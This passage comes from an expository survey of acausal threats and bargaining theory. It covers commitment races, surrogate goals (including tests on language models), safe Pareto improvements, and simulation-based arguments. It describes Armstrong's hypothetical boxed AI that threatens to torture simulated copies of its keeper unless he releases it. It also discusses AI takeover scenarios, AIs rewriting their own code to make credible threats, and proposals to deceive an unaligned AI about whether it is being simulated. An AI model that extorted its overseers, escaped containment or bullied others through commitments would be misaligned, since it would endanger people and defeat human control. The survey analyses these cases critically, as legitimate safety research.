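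This policy helps most when carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener a lot. With G at 100 and k at 20, the target must keep her probability of giving in below one in six, and if punishing her would hurt the threatener very little, that limit is close to zero. She also has to know G and k. Someone who has merely imagined a threatener knows neither, so she can be confident of not encouraging the threat only if she never gives in.

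### Threateners that ignore incentives

Some threateners might punish a refuser even if they had foreseen her refusal, because they enjoy punishing people or were built to carry out every threat. Suppose a fraction u of threateners threaten everyone and always punish refusal, while the rest threaten only people they expect to give in. An agent loses c per threatener if she always gives in and an average of u × H if she always refuses, where H is the harm from punishment. Refusing is therefore better only if u is less than c/H. For example, if H is 10,000 and c is 5, refusing is better only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 threateners always punish refusal. A similar limit applies to how often the blackmailer can make mistakes in mechanical blackmail.

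If the target gives in only to threateners that ignore incentives, every other threatener has a reason to start ignoring them too, for example by handing the decision to a machine that it cannot switch off. She can avoid rewarding this by responding the same way to all threats with the same payoffs, whatever kind of agent makes them. But she will then sometimes suffer the threatened harm from an agent that nothing could have deterred.

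### Commitment races

Agents can end up racing to commit first because being unable to back down is an advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputations. In Chicken, the first driver to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then does best by swerving. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

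In an acausal race, the order of commitments has little to do with clock time. An agent moves first if she fixes her policy before working out what the other has decided, while the other takes her policy into account. Working out the other's decision before committing can therefore leave her worse off. If she works out that a distant being has committed itself to a harsh demand, conceding may be her best option, and the being may have committed itself because it foresaw this. If she had committed earlier, it might have had to adapt to her instead. Agents would do better as a group if they learned about each other before committing, but each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least about the others.

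Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent agents might fail to avoid this danger, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to choose good commitments. He also argued that AIs might make devastating threats even though people who could make them rarely do. People are bad at binding themselves, he said, whereas an AI could alter its own code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect its reputation. He recalled a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked what would have happened if she had been able to carry out any threat she made. He said he held these claims weakly and wasn't certain that the problem was a big one.

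*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it has committed itself. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a weaker claim: if both sides have already committed and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed scheme might still stop the overlap from escalating to disaster.

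### Two ideas of a fair division

Two agents that never bully anyone can still end up fighting if they disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

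For example, suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of a resource, but the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that division maximises the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 66.7 and the second 33.3, so each gets two thirds of the most she could use. If each agent sincerely holds the standard that favours her, their demands add up to 116.7 units, more than the 100 available.

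Giving in some of the time reduces the damage. The second agent thinks 50 each is fair, so she accepts a demand for 66.7 with probability just under 75% (50/66.7). But the deal still fails about a quarter of the time, even though neither agent was trying to exploit the other.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), saw no strong reason to expect superintelligent AIs to bargain similarly enough for their demands to be compatible. He distinguished bargaining, where each party may insist on a different efficient outcome, from problems like the prisoner's dilemma, where all parties would prefer the same cooperative outcome if they could coordinate on it. He still thought that smart agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objected mainly to how confidently others had argued for this.

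### What updateless commitment leaves unsolved

A UDT agent chooses the best policy in advance, so she has no need to bind herself hastily. UDT's defenders point out that she never has to avoid information either, because she can plan how to respond to anything she might learn. The problem remains, though, because she still has to decide how much her later choices should depend on what she discovers about other agents. Making them depend on it heavily lets her adapt to a stubborn opponent, but also gives opponents a reason to be stubborn. She is harder to exploit if her choices hardly depend on it, but she may then end up in conflict with someone who chose the same policy.

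Her prior determines which of these policies looks better. In the game of Chicken above, always going straight is better than the coin toss if she thinks the other driver will swerve more than 97.1% of the time. At 98%, for example, always going straight is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9, compared with 2 for the coin toss. If both drivers start with this belief and commit to going straight, each loses 100, even though each chose the best policy according to her own prior. As DiGiovanni pointed out, people can have reason to risk a conflict even if it turns out badly for everyone.

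Greater intelligence might not solve this, because it helps agents find ways to get a larger share as well as ways to coordinate. Agents who can communicate could agree that no commitment becomes binding until a waiting period has passed, which would give them time to withdraw incompatible demands. But agents who never interact have no way to enforce such a rule.

### Surrogate goals

Because refusal sometimes fails, some researchers have looked for ways to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, reports in *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* that Oesterheld proposed one in unpublished work while there in 2016. Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

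In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still give him the money, since she now finds the sphere horrifying. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless sphere, and she stays alive.

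Suppose Alice gives in 60% of the time. She hands over the money just as often as before, but in the 40% of cases in which she refuses, the threatener now creates a sphere instead of causing a death. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't stop extortion, and Baumann suggested combining it with other defences.

The plan depends on several conditions:

- The new goal must not interfere with Alice's ordinary life. This is why Baumann chose something that hardly ever occurs naturally. Alice could also care about the sphere only when someone makes it as part of a threat, but she would then have to be able to recognise threats.
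- Bob must not want to threaten both goals at once. Baumann thought it might help if Alice minded larger spheres more, so that Bob could raise the stakes by making a larger sphere instead of adding a threat to her life.
- Bob must believe that her values have changed. Once they have, she has a reason to hide this, because anyone who knows about the sphere can use it against her. Baumann therefore thought it would be easier to announce the change before making it.
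- Threatening Alice should be about as attractive as it was before.

The deterrence formula shows why the last condition matters. If Bob loses 20 by killing Alice but only 5 by making the sphere, and G stays at 100, the threat becomes profitable when she gives in more than 1 time in 21, instead of 1 time in 6, so she would face more threats. If he loses more by making the sphere than by killing her, he may go back to threatening her life. He may also punish her for changing her values, to discourage others from doing the same. Baumann saw a similar risk in a firm commitment never to give in, and suggested that an agent might adopt a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment would fall on that goal.

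Keeping the two threats equally attractive requires knowing how they compare. Baumann noted in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that in most settings, one or both sides will lack perfect knowledge of this. The comparison may also change over time, for instance if mining technology makes platinum cheap.

Yudkowsky, who had considered a similar idea independently, objected that it would not be stable. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal or to stop caring about it. Baumann replied that she could commit to keeping her new values. He added that a UDT agent would not need to change her values, because she would act as though she cared about the sphere if that were the best policy.

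One advantage of a surrogate goal against acausal threats is that a being that can predict Alice's response to a threat against her life could presumably also predict the same response to a threat involving the sphere. But people can't easily decide to dread platinum spheres, so Baumann thought the method more realistic for AI systems.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. For example, Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from a local market. In the surrogate version, she threatens to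 burn the $100 instead. The agent should give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one.

Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Oesterheld and colleagues had more success with a three-step method. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates the threat into the equivalent ordinary one, then responds to the translation in a new context. That context leaves out the original message because the model might be less likely to give in if its context showed that the threat was harmless. The researchers also tried training a model specifically for the translation step, and training a model directly on examples of the desired responses.

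Direct training matched the original responses best, and the three-step method was a close second. But direct training had larger side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where a model could stop money from burning and nobody had made a threat, direct training changed the models' choices by about 9%, compared with about 1% to 5% for the three-step method.

The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the results appeared. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced valid three-step responses. The experiment provides some evidence that an AI agent can treat two threats alike, but it tested only the target's behaviour, not whether a real threatener would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

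### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An SPI is a change to the rules of an interaction that leaves nobody worse off, however the parties would have behaved under the original rules. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing on who would have won.

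This is stronger than saying that the new rules look better on average. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or have them each receive $5. To choose, she may have to predict how they would play, which she would not need to do with an SPI.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) constructs a safe Pareto improvement for a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player never concedes, because swerving always gives her more. Before playing, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and reveal them simultaneously. These words are tokens, and the players bind themselves to act and pay each other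 according to which ones appear.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second swerves in the real game and the first pays the second 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 respectively. If both write "dare", they use a shared random device that makes them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so they average −2 each instead of −9.

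Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which of a player's choices has the higher expected utility, so she should play both games the same way. For example, both games have an equilibrium in which each player dares one time in six, but the average payoff there is 2.67 in the original game and 3.83 in the token game. A player who is more stubborn than the other keeps that advantage in the token game, but stubbornness on both sides does less damage.

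The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), by the same two researchers, states this as a formal assumption. The assumption is plausible for players who care only about their payoffs, but a player who knows that a crash is now less serious might dare more often, even if her theory of choice gives her no reason to.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper also shows that SPIs exist in more games if players can destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other or make deals with outsiders. In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, allowing payments in token games substantially increased both the number of SPIs and the gains from them. To deal with outsiders, the players sell a security that pays its owner if the players reach a bad outcome. In one version of Chicken,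 the security pays 24 if both players dare and nothing otherwise. If a buyer expects each player to dare one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players keep this money however they play. The improvement is safe only for the players, because the buyer is gambling.

### Who would agree to an improvement?

Two agents may have several SPIs to choose from and may prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments in their random games tended to make this choice harder, because the players could shift gains from one to the other. So an SPI can remove the need to agree on how the original dispute would have ended, but create a smaller dispute over which SPI to adopt.

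DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) applied the idea to program games in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each program makes its usual demands. If those demands would lead to an inefficient outcome, it proposes a better one and accepts it if the other program's proposal matches. Suppose two agents each demand 60 out of 100 units, and fighting would leave them with 10 each. If they renegotiate, both can get at least 40, the amount each would have had by conceding to the other's demand. DiGiovanni and his colleagues gave conditions under which each agent would want to use a program with this kind of guarantee.

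The guarantee can also encourage larger demands. An agent who is guaranteed 40 whenever the other demands 60 loses nothing by raising her own demand to 80. If the other agent then fails to concede, his guarantee falls from 40 to 20. He would be unwise to take part unless he knew that she would have demanded the same amount without the guarantee. Researchers have not settled how she could show him this, or whether she would have to fix her demand before learning that renegotiation was possible.

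Recent work focuses on AI systems that might rule out SPIs by committing themselves too early. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) described how to test models for such mistakes. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* reported that the organisation had begun these tests and was building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs, but that very limited staff capacity was holding the work back.

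Acausal bargainers can't exchange tokens, pay each other or sell securities to a third party, so they would have more trouble using SPIs than the players in these examples. Each would have to predict that the other had adopted a compatible policy, and if several improvements were available, both would have to guess the same one.

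## What changes if you might be a simulation?

If another agent might be simulating you, your choice may cause it to reward or punish you, so even CDT gives you a reason to respond. A CDT agent ignores a prediction that has already been made, but if the predictor works by running a copy of her, she may be that copy, and her choice may still affect the prediction. How much this matters depends on her self-locating belief, which is her belief about which observer in the world she is.

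Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the player once, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. A CDT player who wants the original to be rich therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box. A selfish simulation would have no such reason to take one box, since the money goes to someone else. But a simulator that punishes the simulation itself can give even a selfish player a reason to comply.

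### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) presents the best-known case of this kind. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, tells him in a message that it has made a duplicate of him, put it in a replica of the base, and given it exactly his experiences. The duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders within ten minutes.

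Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he can't tell whether he is one, because he and the duplicate both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. Elga argues that he should be equally confident that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

This follows from an indifference principle, under which two positions in the same possible world deserve equal credence if they feel exactly alike from the inside. The principle applies only once you believe that your world contains several people in your state. It doesn't require equal credence in the ordinary world and a different world in which you are a brain in a vat, a requirement Elga calls absurd. If you merely imagine a simulator, the principle doesn't help you decide how likely the simulator is to exist.

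Elga defends the principle with a story about a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight, and both men wake up feeling the same. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on anything. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

1. The chance of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, he should still put it at 10%.
3. If he learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, he should still put it at 10%.

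The second claim implies that "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads", and the third implies the same about "duplicate and tails". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely. Their combined probability is 90%, so each has a probability of 45%.

| | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| He is the duplicate | 5% | 45% | 50% |

The argument depends on the third claim. To support it, Elga supposes that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has exactly the information in the third claim. Someone would have woken up feeling like this however the coin landed, so he has learned nothing about how it landed.

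Critics have objected that this argument is circular. Suppose Al starts out 70% confident that he is Al whenever he can't tell which person he is. Waking up would then be evidence for heads, and he should raise its probability from 10% to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. The probability stays at 10% only if he already treats the two identities as equally likely, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga considers an intermediate view like this and rejects it because, he argues, Al's evidence about the coin is the same as it was the night before.

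Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like this one confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin has a known one-half chance of landing heads, but someone who has no idea which of two people he is has no known probability to rely on. If he assigns one half to each possibility, he may be claiming more knowledge than he has.

Dr. Evil's decision holds up fairly well against both objections. If torture is 100 times as bad for him as surrendering, he should surrender even if he thinks there is only a 2% chance that he is the duplicate. He also surrenders if he refuses to assign any probability and judges each option by its worst result. The exact probability matters more when someone tries to gain leverage by making many copies.

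Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion for that reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in vats that share his experiences, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. With 200 of them, he would have only a 1 in 202 chance of being the Force's duplicate, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

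### An AI that claims to be simulating its keeper

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong imagined the threat coming from an AI that is confined to a computer, or "box", and can only exchange text with its keeper, Dave. The AI tells Dave that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. When Dave says he doesn't care, the AI replies that it will put every copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture only those that refuse to release it. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

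Under the indifference principle, if there are N copies and one original, Dave's probability of being a copy is N/(N + 1). With 1,000 copies, that is about 99.9%.

Even under CDT, this doesn't mean Dave should release the AI. A simulated copy who pulls the lever releases nothing, because the lever is simulated too. Let T be how bad Dave thinks his own torture would be, and L how bad he thinks releasing the AI would be. The expected harm is T × N/(N + 1) if he refuses and L/(N + 1) if he pulls the lever, so pulling it is better only if N × T > L. If release would kill 8 billion people and N is 1,000, Dave should refuse unless he considers his torture more than 8 million times as bad as one death. A selfish keeper would give in to a much smaller threat, since he counts only his own death in L. The AI can also easily claim to have made more copies.

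Dave doesn't know that the claims are true, either. An AI that has seen only his typing may be unable to reconstruct his mind. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made 1,000 copies. Elga's principle doesn't settle how likely he is to be one of them, because it doesn't compare different possible worlds, such as one with copies and one without. On one view, Dave would expect the same experiences in either world, so they don't change the 1%, and he has just under a 1% chance of being a copy. Another view weights each world by how many people in it have his experiences. On that view, the copies get a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 out of a total of 11, so he is 91% likely to be one. Philosophers haven't agreed on which view is right, and a hypothetical simulator's leverage depends heavily on the answer.

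### Does the AI gain by torturing anyone?

As with any threat, the AI benefits only if its readiness to torture makes the original Dave more likely to give in. An AI that can simulate Dave accurately learns from its first copy of him what he will do. If he always refuses and wipes the AI as soon as it makes the threat, the AI loses by threatening him.

This defence works under FDT because the original, the copies and the AI's forecast all share Dave's decision procedure. CDT doesn't recommend it to a selfish Dave who has already heard the threat and thinks he is probably a copy. The defence also doesn't help against an AI that doesn't care whether threats benefit it, or one that tortures copies of more compliant people to extort someone who cares about them.

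Dave could instead resolve that if he ever controls a friendly superintelligence, he will have it run a million copies of him in this situation and reward those that refuse. If he trusts himself to do it, his chance of being one of the AI's 1,000 victims falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. But he would first have to gain control of a superintelligence, and other simulators may have more resources.

Armstrong later proposed a different way to handle such cases, called anthropic decision theory. Dave identifies all the decisions linked to his own and chooses as though he controlled all of them, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. He doesn't need to estimate how likely he is to be a copy. In the box case, if the copies exist whatever he decides, he is choosing for all 1,001 people in his position, so he weighs the suffering of 1,000 of them if he refuses against a single escape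 by the AI if he releases it.

What he should do then depends on what he values:

- If he adds up the suffering of every copy, he compares 1,000 × T with L, as the CDT agent did.
- If he cares about how people in his position fare on average, he compares 0.999 × T with L, and making more copies gives the AI almost no extra leverage.
- If he cares only about the world outside the box, the copies count for nothing and he refuses.

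Under this theory, the dispute is therefore about whose suffering Dave counts rather than who he is. He can also treat the AI's forecast of his choice as linked to his decision. If the AI copies only people who would release it, and Dave would refuse, there will be no copies of him to torture.

### Paying an AI to spare its makers

Simulation could also be used to offer rewards, and some writers have proposed using it to protect humanity. In 2007 Rolf Nelson considered a rogue AI whose goal is to carry out some long calculation, and which is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. He suggested promising in advance that if humanity ends up with a friendly AI instead, people will have it build a copy of the rogue AI with the same beliefs and observations. They will switch the copy off if it tries to destroy humanity, and let it finish its calculation if it spares humanity. A real rogue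 AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

Nelson noticed the similarity to Dr. Evil, and guessed in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga would not really surrender, though he admitted the guess was unfalsifiable. He also listed ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or have a built-in axiom that its world is real. It might want something that only counts outside any simulation. If it followed evidential decision theory, it might start simulating copies of itself, which would be another brain race. Nelson thought success was unlikely, but not so unlikely that the attempt was worthless.

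Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* builds on the idea by addressing such an AI directly. It combines several independent reasons for an AI to preserve human lives, and some of its messages are meant to make the AI unsure what kind of reality it is in.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) presents the most detailed version. In its scenario, humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human goals, and settles much of the universe. Humanity then simulates many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of them, the simulators watch what it does. They give it 10 planets in the real universe if it leaves the humans alone and alters its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do so before it becomes intelligent enough to find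 out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms the humans or starts testing its surroundings, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

Let t be the AI's credence that it is in such a test, R the reward and C the cost of mercy. Mercy pays if

t × R > C.

If the reward is 10 planets and sparing Earth means giving up one, t has to exceed 10% for sparing it to be worthwhile. If the AI loses nothing it values by sparing a simulated Earth, it gives up a planet only if it is real, and the threshold drops to 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

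An AI that only wants to survive, or to finish some limited task, might accept stricter terms. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither.

### What fixes the credence?

Whether t is high enough depends on how often civilisations succeed. Suppose a fraction w of civilisations like ours build an aligned superintelligence, and the rest lose control to an unaligned one. Each successful civilisation runs n tests. For every w × n AIs in tests there are then 1 − w real ones, and if no AI can tell which kind it is,

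t = wn/(wn + 1 − w).

If one civilisation in 100 succeeds and runs 1,000 tests, t is 10/10.99, or 91%.

More tests raise t, but each merciful AI needs its own reward. Putting this t into the condition for mercy, and charging C only to real AIs, gives

w × n × R > (1 − w) × C.

If every tested AI passes, a successful civilisation gives away n × R in total. An AI that values every planet equally is indifferent between 1,000 tests that each offer one planet and 10 tests that each offer 100.

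| Civilisations that succeed | Each must pay more than, per planet spared |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 planet |
| 1 in 100 | 99 planets |
| 1 in a million | about a million planets |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² planets |

This calculation assumes that successes and failures both exist, in distant places or in different branches of a quantum multiverse. If only one civilisation will ever exist, success and failure are alternative possibilities, and Elga's principle does not apply. Running more tests would not raise t on the view that left Dave's 1% unchanged. A civilisation could still get the same result with the same total resources by running a single test with one large reward.

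### Soares's case against expecting mercy

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on FDT, argued in 2022 that clever decision theory won't lead an unaligned AI to spare anyone. His usual example is a "paperclipper", an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It cooperates with other agents only when that yields more paperclips. Someone would therefore have to give it something in return for sparing people, and Soares doubted that anyone would.

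He first ruled out paying the AI with resources it leaves us. Suppose it leaves humans half the reachable universe, and they use part of that half to run simulations and reward the AI with 1% of the universe. The AI would end up with at most 51%, when it could have had 100% by taking everything. Matolcsi agreed, so in his proposal the payments come from worlds where humans never lost control.

Soares's most damaging objection concerns w. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of success shouldn't conclude that 20% of the branches starting from today will succeed. The outcome may already be nearly settled, and the 20% may only reflect our ignorance of it. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, successful branches would be so rare that, on Soares's rough estimate, survivors would struggle to obtain a single star for the others even if they traded all their matter for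 it.

Matolcsi replied that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, including ones that diverged 200 years ago, rather than only those branching from the present. Some may be much better coordinated. This raises w, but only if their promises are evidence about tests of AIs like ours. He also suggested that simulators could tamper with an AI's estimate of w, so a real AI couldn't trust a very low estimate. That seems a weak defence, since an AI that distrusts its estimates equally in both directions has no particular reason to be merciful.

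Soares also expected an AI to recognise the real world when it reached it. Reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation within it, and some things, such as the response of a global stock market to superintelligent trades, may be very hard to fake. This is a strong objection to trying to deceive an AI with today's computers. But Matolcsi's simulators would have the resources of many galaxies, and their target would be an AI just intelligent enough to take over the world. Under the rule against testing the simulation, the AI is also supposed to commit itself while it is still easy to fool.

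It is also unclear what simulators would want. Soares asked why they would reward mercy rather than skill at pursuing one's goals, or the manufacture of molecular corkscrews. If simulators with opposite wishes were equally common, Δ would be zero. Matolcsi thought descendants of a species like ours had unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history, and he hoped his own post would be evidence that some of them would reward mercy. The post is evidence that one person wants to do so, and there is less evidence than that for the wishes of most hypothetical simulators.

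### Who would pay?

A civilisation that has already succeeded gains nothing for itself by giving up resources, because its own people are safe and the Earths it wants to save are in worlds it can never reach. This resembles counterfactual mugging, where a player who has seen the coin land tails has to pay for the sake of the case in which it landed heads. An updateless civilisation might give up the resources because the policy looked good before anyone knew which worlds would succeed. A civilisation that reasoned from what it now knows would do so only if it cared about those other Earths and thought its choice affected their fate.

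It would also give up planets where people could have lived. Matolcsi admits this is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being and has to give several planets to save one. He would make the trade anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks a small minority with similar feelings could provide enough planets. Soares suspected that even survivors who cared would prefer to use the resources for their own world.

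The AI may also lose much more than a planet by sparing people. If doing so delays the AI's spread by a year, the AI loses the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach in that time. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million if rival aliens are expanding too. He thinks survivors could easily set aside one part in 10 million. If the loss is one part in 100 million, the amount set aside is ten times C, which is enough only if more than one civilisation in 11 succeeds.

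Rewarding AIs that cooperate might still count as a threat if it involved punishing those that refuse. Soares held that an agent following FDT would ignore threats to run copies of it and make them miserable. Matolcsi rejects such threats on moral grounds and says that even an uncooperative AI should end up glad to have existed. One test for telling a threat from an offer is to consider what the simulators would do if they knew the AI would never respond. By this test, Matolcsi's proposal is an offer for most goals, because the simulators would then have no reason to create the AI, and creating it leaves it no worse off. Nelson's plan to switch off the uncooperative copy is also an offer if the copy would not otherwise have existed.

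Even if the reasoning is sound, it may save few people. The AI might dismiss the idea, and an AI racing its rivals might kill billions during the takeover because the penalty Matolcsi proposes is small compared with the gain from winning. The simulated humans would also matter morally if they were conscious. Matolcsi suggests replacing them with actors or unconscious imitations, or giving them a happy afterlife.

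*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", an engineered worldview that would give AI systems the belief that they are in a simulation instead of leaving them to infer it. The proposal draws on forensic psychology research in which psychopaths behave less antisocially when they believe that they are constantly monitored and that consequences are inevitable. It does not require anyone to keep a promise in the far future, but an AI that examined the belief might find that it had no better evidence for it than Nelson's rogue AI had.

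If an AI in our position should think it is probably in a simulation, perhaps we should too. Matolcsi tentatively concluded that this shouldn't change how we act, because we have no clear idea what our simulators would reward, apart from ordinary morality.

### Simulators inside a simplicity prior

So far, the chance of being in a simulation has depended on counting copies. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that a reasoner could give great weight to simulators simply because it prefers simple explanations.

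Christiano's argument concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way to predict any sequence of data. It assigns every possible computer program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that fail to reproduce the data so far and uses the rest to predict the next data. In his example, an AI uses the prior to predict what a camera will record, and people base economically important decisions on those predictions.

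A program that predicts the camera's data might simulate our universe and output what the camera records. But some short programs simulate other universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching squares on a grid on and off produce complex patterns. If such a universe runs for long enough, it may contain intelligent beings with aims of their own. They might work out that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior, and that some program reads its output from a particular place in their universe. They can then control what the program predicts by controlling what happens there.

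They would reproduce our camera's data correctly for long enough to keep their program under consideration. Then, at an important moment, they would change the prediction to make us act as they wished. They could even make the prediction conditional, so that the AI expected disaster unless it did what they wanted.

Whether this works depends on the programs' lengths. The honest program has to specify our universe and then pick out one camera in it. The manipulative program has to specify a simple universe and a place to read from, and leaves the beings there to find the camera. If the manipulative program is 10 bits shorter, it starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, and it keeps that advantage as long as both programs predict the data equally well. But if the beings have to divide their efforts equally among a million reasoners, the manipulative program loses about 20 bits, and the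 honest program ends up with about 1,000 times its weight.

Christiano admitted that his original post was unclear. In a comment on Michael Cohen's critical post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he retold the argument by asking how our own civilisation might behave if it came to believe it was living inside the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior. He didn't present this scenario as realistic.

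Some critics doubt that the beings could find the right place to control, because the beings can't observe which part of their universe a program reads. They would have to guess, and their guesses could be no better than the prior itself. Christiano's defenders answer that the beings don't have to be right often. Among programs that contain the beings, the share in which they produce useful predictions only has to be larger than the share of honest programs that happen to pick out our camera. Neither side can calculate these shares, and a difference of a few dozen bits would decide which side is right.

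The discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, and the beings live inside computer programs, so they can study and influence only a computable approximation of it. Their influence on the approximation may not carry over to the prior itself. A defender of the argument replied that theorists study idealisations because doing so helps them understand the approximations. That is often true, but here the approximation may remove the danger. Simulating an entire universe takes an enormous number of steps, and a practical reasoner has to prefer programs that finish quickly. If it penalised programs by one bit for each doubling of the running time, a program that took 10⁴⁰ steps would receive a penalty of about 133 bits, which could easily outweigh any advantage from being short. The honest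 simulation of our universe would receive a similar penalty, so the reasoner would rely mostly on rougher, faster models that contain nobody.

An AI could also adopt a policy of acting as though it were outside any simulation, which would leave the beings with no reason to manipulate it. Dave protects himself from the boxed AI similarly, by refusing every time. But this defense depends on choosing how to respond to a threat, and a system that takes its predictions straight from the prior makes no such choice. Its hypotheses already include the manipulators, and its designers would have to change how it forms beliefs to exclude them.

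## Do possible agents with opposite demands cancel out?

Threats from possible agents with opposite demands weaken each other, but they probably don't cancel exactly. If the threatened harm has no upper limit, a slight difference between two tiny probabilities can still make complying the better choice. Someone who wants to ignore such agents must therefore argue that she can't tell which probability is larger, or limit how much weight she gives to tiny probabilities.

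### Pascal's wager and the many gods

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that it is prudent to live as a believer because a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only finite pleasures if God doesn't. This makes H infinite in the inequality p × Δ × H > c, so the left-hand side exceeds any finite c, however unlikely it is that God exists.

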